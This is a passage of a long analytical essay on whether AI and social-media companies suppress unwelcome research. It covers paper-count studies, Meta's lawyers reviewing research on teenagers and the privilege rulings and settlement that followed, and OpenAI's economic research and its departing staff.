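Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks, and blame commercial incentives and a focus on possible future catastrophes. The raw counts of papers are low, but companies and universities devoted about the same small share of their research to persuasion, auditing and copyright. Companies devoted a much smaller share than universities to medicine and misinformation, and twice the share to accuracy.

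Companies publish many papers on accuracy even though made-up facts are among the best-known faults of their products, which suggests that they don't simply suppress embarrassing subjects. They may publish on it because customers already know about the problem and want to hear that someone is fixing it. Counting papers by keyword doesn't separate those that announce a fix from those that report how badly the company's own model performs.

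A missing topic doesn't prove suppression either. None of the company papers covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The companies may have studied these subjects and withheld the results, never studied them, or published work that the search missed. A search for "addictive" would not find a paper on "emotional dependence", and the study left out system cards, the documents in which companies report many of their safety tests. Universities would also probably publish more on medicine than companies even if no company ever blocked a paper, because many universities work closely with hospitals.

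Counting published papers can show where to look for suppression, but proving it takes evidence from inside a company. Strauss and colleagues found that published research fell across the board between 2023 and 2024, and particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the lab may be holding papers back to protect its competitive position, and that it has moved from pure research towards building Gemini. The suggestion about holding papers back comes from the Financial Times report, so the study doesn't independently confirm it. The move towards Gemini could also reduce publication without an embargo, because researchers working on a product write fewer papers.

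### Which papers help a competitor

The commercial case for secrecy is strong when a paper explains how to build something. Google pays for the failed attempts as well as the successful one, while a competitor that reads the paper gets the result for free. If companies can't profit from their discoveries, they may also fund less research.

Some people worried about AI safety support secrecy for a different reason. The essay *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* praises DeepMind for avoiding publicity and, its author suspects, leaving some of its research unpublished. The author expects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to kill everyone, and thinks that publishing methods speeds up the race. Someone who finds that prediction far too confident could still agree that labs shouldn't publish some dangerous techniques.

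Secrecy also harms science. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she doubted DeepMind would release a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Biologists around the world use AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. Her company makes AI tools for scientists, so it benefits, as many others do, when large labs give research away.

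None of these arguments for secrecy works well for an unfavourable comparison. Suppose DeepMind's researchers found that Gemini gave dangerous medical advice in 6% of test conversations and a competing model did so in 2%. The competitor would learn nothing from those numbers about how to build a better model. It could also run a similar test itself, because anyone can pay to use Gemini. Publishing the result would hurt Google's reputation and sales because customers would know which model was safer.

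Such a paper might contain details worth protecting, such as a description of an unreleased model or the exact questions that produce the dangerous advice. Google could remove the questions, or fix the fault before publishing, as its responsible-disclosure policy already requires for other companies' products. A six-month wait might be reasonable in that case, but a permanent refusal would need another justification.

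Google publishes comparisons with competitors when Gemini wins. At the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it said that the model beat competitors on industry tests by "meaningful margins". Google could fairly say that it doesn't employ scientists to advertise its competitors, and that readers would distrust its comparisons anyway. But if DeepMind holds back the comparisons that Gemini loses, readers can't tell how much weight to give the ones it wins.

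## Meta's lawyers and its research on young users, 2021–2026

Most of the known disputes at Google and DeepMind were about papers that researchers wanted to publish. At Meta, lawyers also advised on internal studies and slides, and lawsuits over Facebook and Instagram have brought some of that advice into court records. The research concerned social media and virtual reality, not AI models, but Meta also develops AI, and the records give an unusually detailed view of legal review, in which company lawyers examine research plans, drafts or slides and may advise changes.

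### Before and after the Haugen leak

In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, ran a study called Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen. Participants stopped using Facebook for a week and afterwards reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. The company stopped the work and didn't publish the result. Reuters described the study in November 2025, citing court filings by school districts suing Meta. A Meta spokesman said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. Internally, staff had blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about Facebook.

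This is a real weakness, because people know whether they have given up Facebook, and anyone who has read that it makes users miserable may expect to feel better without it. But any study that asks people to stop using an app has this problem, so Meta could have foreseen it when it designed the study. According to the same court papers, one of Meta's researchers wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. It would help to know whether Meta ever dropped a study with this weakness when the result was in its favour.

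Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked tens of thousands of the company's documents in 2021 and testified to a Senate subcommittee. An anonymous online summary, pq-cybarg's *Meta / Facebook / Instagram*, lists the most quoted figures, citing NPR. About 13.5% of teenage girls said Instagram had made suicidal thoughts worse, and about 17% said it had worsened eating disorders. The girls were judging Instagram's effect on themselves, so their answers can't show how they would have felt without it, but such answers would still give a company good reason to investigate further.

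Within weeks, Meta allegedly tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children, race and harassment. The Washington Post reported this in September 2025 from documents that current and former employees gave to Congress. Meta reportedly told researchers they could reduce the risk by involving lawyers, so that their discussions would be covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court evidence. They could also describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

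Jason Sattizahn, who had studied Meta's virtual-reality products, was among these employees. He told a Senate subcommittee that month that his team had found children in Germany receiving sexual demands in virtual reality, and that Meta had told the researchers to erase the evidence. Meta said the employees had selected documents to create a false narrative. It added that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. Research therefore continued, but the number of approvals doesn't show what happened to the unwelcome findings.

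Outsiders mostly have Sattizahn's word against Meta's on these points. Four documents from 2022 and 2023 are better evidence, because researchers wrote them for one another at the time.

### The four documents

The District of Columbia sued Meta under D.C. consumer-protection law in October 2023, and Meta began handing over internal documents in January 2024. In 2025 the District's lawyers told Meta that four of the documents seemed to contain legal advice, and Meta demanded them back, claiming privilege. Outsiders know about the advice only because Meta had handed over those documents, apparently by mistake.

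In documents dating from November 2022 to July 2023, Meta's researchers told each other what the company's lawyers had advised. Meta already faced related lawsuits in a federal court in California at the time. The documents are second-hand accounts of the advice, though Meta did not dispute their accuracy. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read them privately before issuing her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* on 23 October 2025.

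Peter Kang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the California litigation, later examined the same four documents. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, quotes his ruling at length. The two judges described the documents quite differently:

| Document | Williams's description | Kang's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Lawyers advised researchers to remove parts showing that Meta knew of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them | Staff discussed a possible change to a study proposal, but the wording ultimately stayed the same |
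| 3 | Lawyers tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the lawsuits | Staff discussed redesigning a study with lawyers, and the disputed messages didn't mention altering evidence |
| 4 | Lawyers gave advice on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content | Lawyers suggested several changes to the slides, and the slides changed |

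Williams noted that lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block", "button[] up", "limit" and "update" their research. Blocking a study because of a lawsuit prevents a finding from being made, which is more worrying than asking for an update, since the lawyer may only want a draft to be accurate. Williams's order quotes the verbs without the sentences around them, so readers can't tell how much of the advice was of each kind.

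### Probable cause of misconduct

The District gave Williams three reasons to let it keep the documents, and she rejected the first two. The first was that Meta hadn't described the documents properly in its privilege log, the list of documents that a party withholds as confidential legal advice. The second was that Meta had given up its privilege through public statements. In October 2021, Meta's president of global affairs had denied in an interview that the company commissioned research and then hid it. Williams reasoned that a general statement to the press about research doesn't reveal any particular legal advice.

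She accepted the third argument, which relied on the crime-fraud exception. This removes the privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, similar misconduct. Under D.C. law, the party that wants the advice must show probable cause to believe two things:

- the client consulted a lawyer to get help with a crime or fraud
- the client misused the lawyer's advice or services

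Williams used a broad version of the exception, which also covers misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". In such a system each side gathers and presents evidence against the other, so a trial depends on neither side hiding what it knows. During a lawsuit about teenagers' mental health, Meta's lawyers had told researchers to amend their work to limit the company's liability. Williams thought a reasonable person could believe the purpose was to obscure that liability.

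Williams wrote in a footnote that she had concluded only that there was probable cause to think Meta had acted on advice to engage in a crime, fraud or misconduct. Probable cause requires much less proof than a verdict. She was not asked to decide whether Meta had in fact acted on such advice, so her order is not a finding of fraud.

Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). A researcher could leave a finding out of a presentation without contradicting that denial.

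Meta asked Williams to reconsider, and she refused on 5 January 2026. She said the company couldn't use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). She also gave a new reason for applying the exception, saying the messages were direct evidence of consumer fraud.

### The surviving drafts

On 12 January Kang reached the opposite conclusion. He agreed that the privilege could not cover a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence or alter it irreversibly. But he found that Meta had kept the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice, so nothing had been lost. Meta had already produced seven versions of MYST, the study discussed in Documents 1 and 2. It had also kept, but not yet handed over, earlier versions of the proposal.

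Kang ordered Meta to give the plaintiffs the missing drafts, which would let them see every change. He also left the plaintiffs free to try again if Meta failed to produce the drafts or if the drafts turned out not to exist, since either would remove one of the main grounds for his ruling.

The judges worked from different evidence. Kang asked both sides for more information and considered sworn statements from the employees involved, while Williams had refused to consider such statements. Kang also pointed out that D.C. law and the law he had to apply define the exception slightly differently.

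Berman dates the ruling 5 June 2026. Some of its text matches quotations from the January order, so the June document is probably a public copy of that order. Kang issued another refusal in an order dated 18 May, which the court unsealed on 2 June. State attorneys general had again tried to obtain employees' exchanges with lawyers who urged changes to a slide deck. Kang ordered Meta to produce the original slides but let it withhold the exchanges, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

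On 15 January, a state court in Los Angeles hearing similar lawsuits also refused to apply the exception. It held that the privilege covers a lawyer's advice to a company on what to research in future, how to describe the research and whether to publish it. The company loses that protection only if it destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. Under this rule, a lawyer's advice not to begin or release a study will normally stay secret.

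Kang's test makes sense for a court, because plaintiffs who have both versions of a document can show jurors what changed. It is much less useful for judging how well a company handles unwelcome findings. The slides in Document 4 were for Meta's executives. If lawyers had a finding removed from the slides, the executives could have made decisions without it, even though the original version was archived. Parents and outside researchers wouldn't have had the archive either.

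The drafts were available partly because Meta was already being sued, and companies in a lawsuit must keep relevant documents. A lab that doesn't expect a lawsuit is freer to delete old drafts. Even in Meta's case, the plaintiffs might not have known which drafts to ask for if the company hadn't accidentally released the researchers' messages.

### The case for confidential advice

Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's orders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, supported Meta in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). They argued that Williams's reasoning could remove the privilege from ordinary advice. A lawyer might ask an engineer not to write "this is negligence" in a note, because the engineer isn't qualified to draw that conclusion and an opponent could quote it in court. Leaving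 the phrase out makes liability harder to prove, so the lawyer's request might count as "obfuscating" the company's liability if that word is defined loosely.

The business groups were right that the word is too vague. Companies need to be able to ask lawyers whether a plan is legal, and they will ask less candidly if opponents may read the answer. The groups also had a good procedural complaint, since Williams could have considered the sworn statements before deciding what the messages meant.

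However, although lawyers know more than engineers about what counts as negligent, they don't usually know more than researchers about how teenagers develop. According to Williams, the lawyers wanted the passages in Documents 1 and 2 removed because investigators could use them, which would be a reason to remove them even if they were accurate.

On 16 July 2026 the appeals court denied Meta's petition for a writ of mandamus, an order that a higher court can issue to correct a lower court before a case ends. The judges said they could grant the writ only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The court found only that Williams wasn't so obviously wrong that it had to intervene, and did not decide whether she was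 right.

### Business advice from a lawyer

All of these rulings started from the assumption that the messages contained legal advice. In August 2026 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing the California litigation, questioned that assumption. Four states' claims against Meta had just gone to trial, and the states wanted Sattizahn to testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta asked the judge to keep his communications with those lawyers out of the trial.

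Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude all the disputed documents and said she would consider each one separately, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). Federal courts in the western United States decide whether a communication is privileged by looking at its primary purpose. Gonzalez Rogers thought that communications about ongoing research mainly served the business, so a lawyer's comments on it were business advice and not privileged. She said she would not enforce the privilege for "a lawyer with a business hat on" who told a researcher to change things.

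This approach could apply to far more legal review than the crime-fraud exception. A plaintiff would not need to show that anyone planned a fraud, because the advice would never have been privileged. Bringing a lawyer into a research meeting would then protect a company much less than Meta seems to have expected, judging by the employees' documents.

But lawyers often give both kinds of advice in the same sentence. For example, "Cut this paragraph, because regulators could say we broke the law" is both an instruction about a research report and a legal opinion. David Levine, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the newspaper that the distinction tends to be a "judgment call". Gonzalez Rogers let Meta withhold one document because it consisted entirely of legal opinion. She also doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram. The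 judge in Los Angeles, applying California's different rule on privilege, had restricted Sattizahn's testimony.

Gonzalez Rogers then explained what a jury could hear even when a lawyer's message was privileged. Suppose a researcher writes report A, a lawyer privately tells the researcher to change it, and the company publishes the revised version as report A1. The lawyer's message can stay secret, but the researcher can still testify about what was in A, as long as that part isn't legal advice.

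For example, A might state that 20% of teenagers in a survey had seen posts about self-harm in the past week, while A1 states only that some teenagers had seen them. Jurors could hear about the 20% and compare the two reports. But they wouldn't hear the lawyer's reason for the change, so they would have to decide whether the change was meant to fix an error or hide a problem.

Her solution works only if a report A exists. When lawyers persuade a company not to run a study, there is no earlier version and no missing number, and the advice may be the only sign that anyone considered the question. Document 3, about blocking or redesigning research, is closest to this situation. The privilege therefore protects a company most when it involves its lawyers before the research begins.

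The four documents were a tiny part of the material that Meta had tried to keep confidential. In March 2026 plaintiffs in the California litigation said they would seek sanctions over more than 73,841 documents that Meta had removed from its privilege logs and handed over months after the deadline for gathering facts (Atkins, 2026, *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*). The delay shows that a company can keep a document from an opponent for a long time by calling it privileged, even if it later drops the claim. The number of documents doesn't show that Meta misused the privilege deliberately, because mistakes are common in a case of this size.

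### The August 2026 settlement

On 21 August, Gonzalez Rogers gave her view of the lawyers' comments. Meta settled with the states five days later, so no higher court reviewed her view in that case.

News reports give different amounts for the settlement, mostly because they count different things. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement at up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, which brings the total to about $18 billion. Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) uses a lower figure in its headline, but its account of the payments comes to about $17 billion:

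- $1.2 billion a year for ten years, or $12 billion
- up to $500 million a year more, or $5 billion, if other major platforms adopt similar protections

About $5 billion of the main agreement therefore depends partly on what Meta's competitors do. Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether Meta would ever have to pay that part.

Sources also differ on the number of states. *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) counts the states in the federal lawsuit, but states that were not part of that case also joined the settlement. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas, which has its own agreement, brings the total to 48 states.

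Meta did not admit wrongdoing, but it agreed to limit teenagers' time on its platforms, improve its age checks and stop making misleading statements about its safety features. Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day, after a hearing where she raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The settlement also ended the District of Columbia's own lawsuit, so that case will not establish whether Meta used its lawyers' advice to commit fraud.

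The most important term for research provides for an independent auditor to check whether Meta keeps its promises. The auditor can speak to staff and see company data, systems and records, but has no right to privileged material. The distinction between legal and business advice will therefore matter long after the trial. If Meta treats its lawyers' comments on a study as legal advice, the auditor may not be able to see why the study changed.

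The auditor must also publish summaries. In *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*, Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack point out that Meta can keep information out of the summaries by classing it as nonpublic, proprietary or confidential. They add that the auditor's role may end after five years, although the agreement lasts for ten. Meta announced that it would also set up an independent foundation to support research on teenagers' well-being, but Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack could find no such obligation in the settlement. Both advocate stronger regulation, but readers can check the two limits on the auditor against the agreement.

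The settlement deals more with how Meta's products affect teenagers than with how the company handles unwelcome findings. None of the main terms the states announced requires Meta to publish its internal research or stops its lawyers from advising researchers to change it.

### Whether exposure deters research

According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't release its user research because he had seen during a famous leak (presumably Haugen's) how it could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented".

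He has a point, because a figure from an internal slide can be widely repeated without the wording of the question or the number of people who answered it. Lawyers can also use a careless line for years. On the last full day of the California trial, the states showed an Instagram design director a 2023 slide that read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine". He had co-written the slides but said he didn't remember writing that one.

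The risk that journalists will misread research is a better argument for publishing complete studies than for keeping them all internal. Leaks usually show readers only what the leaker happened to have. If Meta published the full survey, with its questions and methods, other researchers could correct journalists who misread it. Some journalists would still misread it, as they do with university research.

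A stronger argument for secrecy is that companies will stop studying harm if the results keep ending up in court. The states' claims against Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and messages, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. After seeing a settlement of up to $17.1 billion, a lawyer at another company could reasonably advise against similar studies. The business groups that supported Meta similarly predicted that companies unsure of their privilege would censor their own communications.

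Parts of Meta's history support the argument. Meta allegedly tightened its research rules soon after Haugen's leak, and the lawyers in Document 3 reportedly wanted to block or redesign a study because of lawsuits. Employees also allege that lawyers told them not to collect data on children in virtual reality, which, if true, would be the same kind of avoidance.

Other evidence fits poorly with the idea that the leak made Meta abandon research on harm. Meta stopped Project Mercury before the leak, so it was willing to drop an unwelcome study without that pressure. More than a year after the leak, its researchers were still designing a study of teenagers and preparing slides about harmful content. It was also working with academics on studies of the 2020 US election. The evidence suggests that the leak led Meta to involve more lawyers and choose its words more carefully, but not that it abandoned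 research on harm.

To tell whether the 2021 leak led Meta to run fewer sensitive studies, one would need to know how many it began each year before and after 2021, and how many proposals it turned down. Nobody outside Meta seems to have these numbers. Even with them, a fall might have other causes, since Meta laid off thousands of people in 2022 and 2023. A comparison with similar companies that had no major leak would help, but news of Meta's leak may have made them more cautious too.

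A fall in the number of studies would not by itself show that exposure does more harm than good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company secretly runs 100 studies of possible harm a year and fixes 10 of the problems they find. After a leak it runs only 60, but public pressure leads it to fix 20 problems, so users are better off. If it instead keeps acting on a tenth of its findings, it fixes 6 problems and users are worse off. People who make the deterrence argument tend to assume the second case, in which secret research leads to changes and exposure doesn't increase the share of findings the company acts on.

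The law can strengthen or weaken the incentive to avoid research. One dispute in the states' case was how much Meta knew about children under 13 on its platforms. When a company's liability depends on what it knew, counting those children can create legal trouble it would otherwise have avoided. If the law instead required the company to count them, its lawyers would have much less reason to advise against doing so.

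## OpenAI's economic and policy research, 2023–2026

A lab can prevent unwelcome findings before anyone writes a paper by choosing which studies get staff and data. Economists who study only how much time a chatbot saves workers, but not how many people their employers stop hiring, will publish good news, all of which may be true. People who worked at OpenAI have described roughly this kind of pressure, but nobody has publicly identified a paper that the company suppressed.

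### The board member's paper

In October 2023 Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board, published "Decoding Intentions" with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper was about costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if they back down or break a promise. Two of its three case studies, one on military AI and one on governments' statements about democratic values, had little to do with OpenAI. The third was about companies that release language models.

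In that case study, Toner and her coauthors criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that it may have started, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. They praised Anthropic for initially holding back its chatbot, Claude.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Toner that the paper had put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it over a data breach. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote in an email seen by the New York Times and quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. Toner replied that it was an academic paper about policy. Anonymous sources told the newspaper that Altman also raised the question of removing her from the board.

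Altman was right that a regulator might take a director's criticism more seriously than an outsider's. But in the quoted parts of his email, he wrote about the damage the paper could do, not whether it was accurate. OpenAI's board was also responsible for supervising him on behalf of a nonprofit, so a director who couldn't criticise the company in public would have been less useful.

In a 2024 interview, Toner said that after the paper came out, Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. At the time of the alleged lying, the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman, so the paper was not the only cause of what followed. They fired him in November 2023, he returned within days, and Toner left the board.

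CSET published the paper, so OpenAI could not have blocked it. The dispute shows what Altman thought of public criticism from inside the company, but not how OpenAI treated papers by its own staff.

### Brundage's departure

Miles Brundage wrote some of OpenAI's rules for publishing research. He spent more than six years at the company, where he ran policy research and later advised on its readiness for artificial general intelligence. When he left in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that so many people now reviewed OpenAI's work from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He called some publishing constraints in industry reasonable, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much".

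His other reasons were that he lacked time for some research, wanted to be less biased, and thought he had done much of what he set out to do. He couldn't say which reason mattered most. He didn't say that OpenAI had stopped a paper because its conclusions were unwelcome. A review can wear down an author because it involves too many people, whatever the paper concludes.

Brundage also wrote in his post that the economic research team would move under Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist, a change that attracted less attention. The team, under Pamela Mishkin, had been part of Brundage's AGI Readiness group.

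### The "advocacy arm" complaint

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harms of AI, such as lost jobs. According to Futurism's *Closed Book*, Wired's four sources said that at least two members of the economic research team had left over this.

Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, left in September 2025 and now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Other outlets made his complaint sound harsher. Futurism's summary, for example, described the team as acting like a "propaganda arm". The tension Cunningham described is a milder complaint,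 because the team may still have been doing both jobs.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal message that he didn't want staff to avoid hard subjects. But OpenAI, he wrote, was also "an actor in the world" that had released the technology under study, so people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes", meaning that it should build solutions as well as raise problems.

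This is a sensible aim for a company, but it is awkward as a rule for its researchers. Economists who find that employers hire fewer junior staff after buying ChatGPT may not know what to do about it. Waiting for a solution would delay publication, perhaps for years, and governments or universities might find one sooner if they knew about the problem.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had hired Chatterji and had since widened the scope of its economic research. That is evidence that OpenAI had not lost interest in the subject, but it doesn't address the complaint, which was about which results the company published.

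Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane became known for political damage control for President Bill Clinton. Researchers on Chatterji's team wouldn't need an order to see which results would please Lehane. But the reporting line only shows a conflict of interest, and Chatterji may have protected his team from it.

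### What OpenAI published

One way to test the complaint is to compare what OpenAI published before and after it. The company had once invited unwelcome findings fairly openly. When it released its first public research agenda on the economics of language models, it asked outside researchers to help study its products' effects. In 2023 its staff, including Mishkin, and outside coauthors estimated in "GPTs are GPTs" that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. Those figures measure exposure, meaning what the technology could help with, and don't predict job losses.

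By late 2025 OpenAI's tone was more promotional. In a September policy paper on jobs, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it couldn't predict "X jobs by Y date" but could offer workers excellent training in AI. Chatterji's team then announced that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

The main publications since Wired's report are:

- *April 2026*: a framework that sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether AI is likely to automate them, reorganise them, expand them or change them little.
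- *June 2026*: the same method applied to the European Union, in OpenAI's *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity*.
- *September 2026*: a study of people who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, in OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026).
- *October 2026*: data on how consumers use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries, in OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026).
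- *November 2026*: a study of freelance work with Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers.

The April framework contains the clearest bad news. According to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), it puts 18% in the group at highest near-term risk of automation, which includes data entry and bookkeeping. If that means 18% of jobs, the group contains nearly 27 million. People in the most vulnerable jobs were already using AI for three times as many of their relevant tasks as people in less exposed jobs.

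OpenAI presented these numbers calmly. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (OpenAI, 2026) includes the heading "Early evidence does not show a simple displacement pattern" and explains that an occupation can survive even if AI can do many of its tasks, for instance because customers want a human or lower prices bring in more work. This is sound economics. The full report, *The AI jobs transition framework*, warns against "understating long-run impact" as well as overstating immediate disruption. It calls the transition "a force we can shape, not simply observe", which is close to what Kwon had told staff.

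Chatterji made a similar argument at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, saying that the mass job losses people feared hadn't happened and that software jobs had held up better than many predicted. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported his remarks in 杨's article *AI会带来失业？* ("Will AI cause unemployment?").

OpenAI's website files the April, June and September reports under "Global Affairs", the name of Lehane's department, and the October data under "Research". Readers can't tell from these labels who edited a report. The October release best protects readers from selective publication, because outsiders can download the data and use it to study questions that OpenAI didn't choose. They would still need other data on hiring and pay to learn what happened to workers.

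### Two studies of Upwork

The November study shows how much the choice of headline can matter. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* announced shifting demand for freelance work and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the details. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same line of work and month, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts, freelancers doing AI-related work worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

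These figures come from different sets of contracts, so they can't be combined into one freelancer's income. Still, they suggest that the larger budgets mostly paid for more work, not better-paid work. OpenAI and Upwork released both numbers but put the more exciting one in the headline.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, independently studied the same website, following 49,610 freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their prices became more useful.

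Both studies can be right because AI-related work, such as building a chatbot for a client, is different from work exposed to AI, such as writing copy for clients who now use ChatGPT. A company that sells AI has an obvious reason to emphasize AI-related work.

OpenAI has published some unfavourable results since Wired's report, usually with a reassuring explanation. This is evidence against a blanket ban on bad news. Cunningham may still have been right, because he left before any of these studies appeared and the company may have become more open after the criticism. The reassuring explanations could come from a team that plays down bad news or from careful economists who think the public is too worried, and they may be correct.

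### The Economic Research Exchange

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange, which pays outside researchers to study AI's economic effects using the company's data. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised "credible, independent evidence". By August it had posted its first 14 projects, by researchers at universities including Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley.

In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) set out who controls each stage:

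| Stage | Terms |
|---|---|
| Choice of question | Researchers propose, and OpenAI selects partly by relevance to its own priorities |
| Money | $25,000 per project, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant |
| Data | OpenAI approves access under a non-disclosure agreement and never shares conversations |
| Design and analysis | Researchers keep their independence and do the work themselves |
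| Early results | Researchers share them with OpenAI |
| Publication | Researchers go through an agreed OpenAI review |

Unwelcome answers could easily come from some of OpenAI's suggested questions, such as which jobs AI is displacing, who isn't benefiting from AI, and whether businesses become too dependent on a few platforms. The ban on sharing conversations is easy to defend because people tell ChatGPT private things, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check how the company classified those conversations.

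The publication terms are the weak point. OpenAI reviews papers for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". An outsider could judge an objection on privacy grounds, but "context" is much broader. If a researcher found that firms using ChatGPT cut junior hiring by 8%, OpenAI might fairly ask for a sentence about other causes of the fall, or it might ask for three paragraphs on new jobs, which would make the 8% figure hard to find.

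The request sets no time limit for this review and no procedure for disagreements. It also doesn't guarantee that anything will become public, because a memo satisfies the requirement that each project produce at least one written output. The research contract in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* was stronger, with a thirty-day review and a right to give a complete account of the results. OpenAI described its terms as preliminary, so the signed agreements may be better or worse.

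Professors with university salaries can resist a bad edit more easily than employees can. But they may hope to use OpenAI's data again, and few other organisations have anything like it.

### When pessimism pays

Anthropic has talked about job losses much more openly than OpenAI. In contrasting the two companies, eWeek points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large amounts of white-collar work. Since 2025 Anthropic has also published an Economic Index, which measures how people use Claude at work and how often they hand over a whole task instead of working on it with the model.

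Unlike the Index, Amodei's warnings are a chief executive's forecasts rather than findings by staff, so they are little evidence of how Anthropic would treat an embarrassing result from its economists. No comparable complaint from those economists seems to be public, which could mean that they are freer or only that none of them has complained to a reporter.

Pessimism can also help a company. A warning that AI will soon do the work of junior lawyers suggests to law firms and investors that the product is powerful. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would suit it. Sacks spoke for an administration that emphasised AI's benefits, so he had his own reasons to dismiss the warnings. But Brundage, who wanted policymakers to act faster, also noticed that people often dismiss claims of rapid progress as hype when they come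 from industry, and he looked forward to making such claims from outside it.

Under the idea of costly signals from Toner's paper, a warning is more believable if it hurts the company that issues it. Amodei's warning drew criticism from the White House, but it may also have attracted customers, so its net effect on Anthropic is hard to judge. A gloomy forecast is therefore a poor test of whether a lab publishes findings against its own interest. A better test for Anthropic would be whether it published a study showing that Claude saves most office workers very little time.

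## Confidentiality rules, exit agreements and dismissals, 2024–2026

A lab can influence who learns of a finding because the people who know about it have signed contracts, own shares and want to keep their jobs. After leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage and Tom Cunningham described what had frustrated them about doing research there. If Brundage had left six months earlier, he could have lost his shares in the company for such remarks.

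### OpenAI's exit papers

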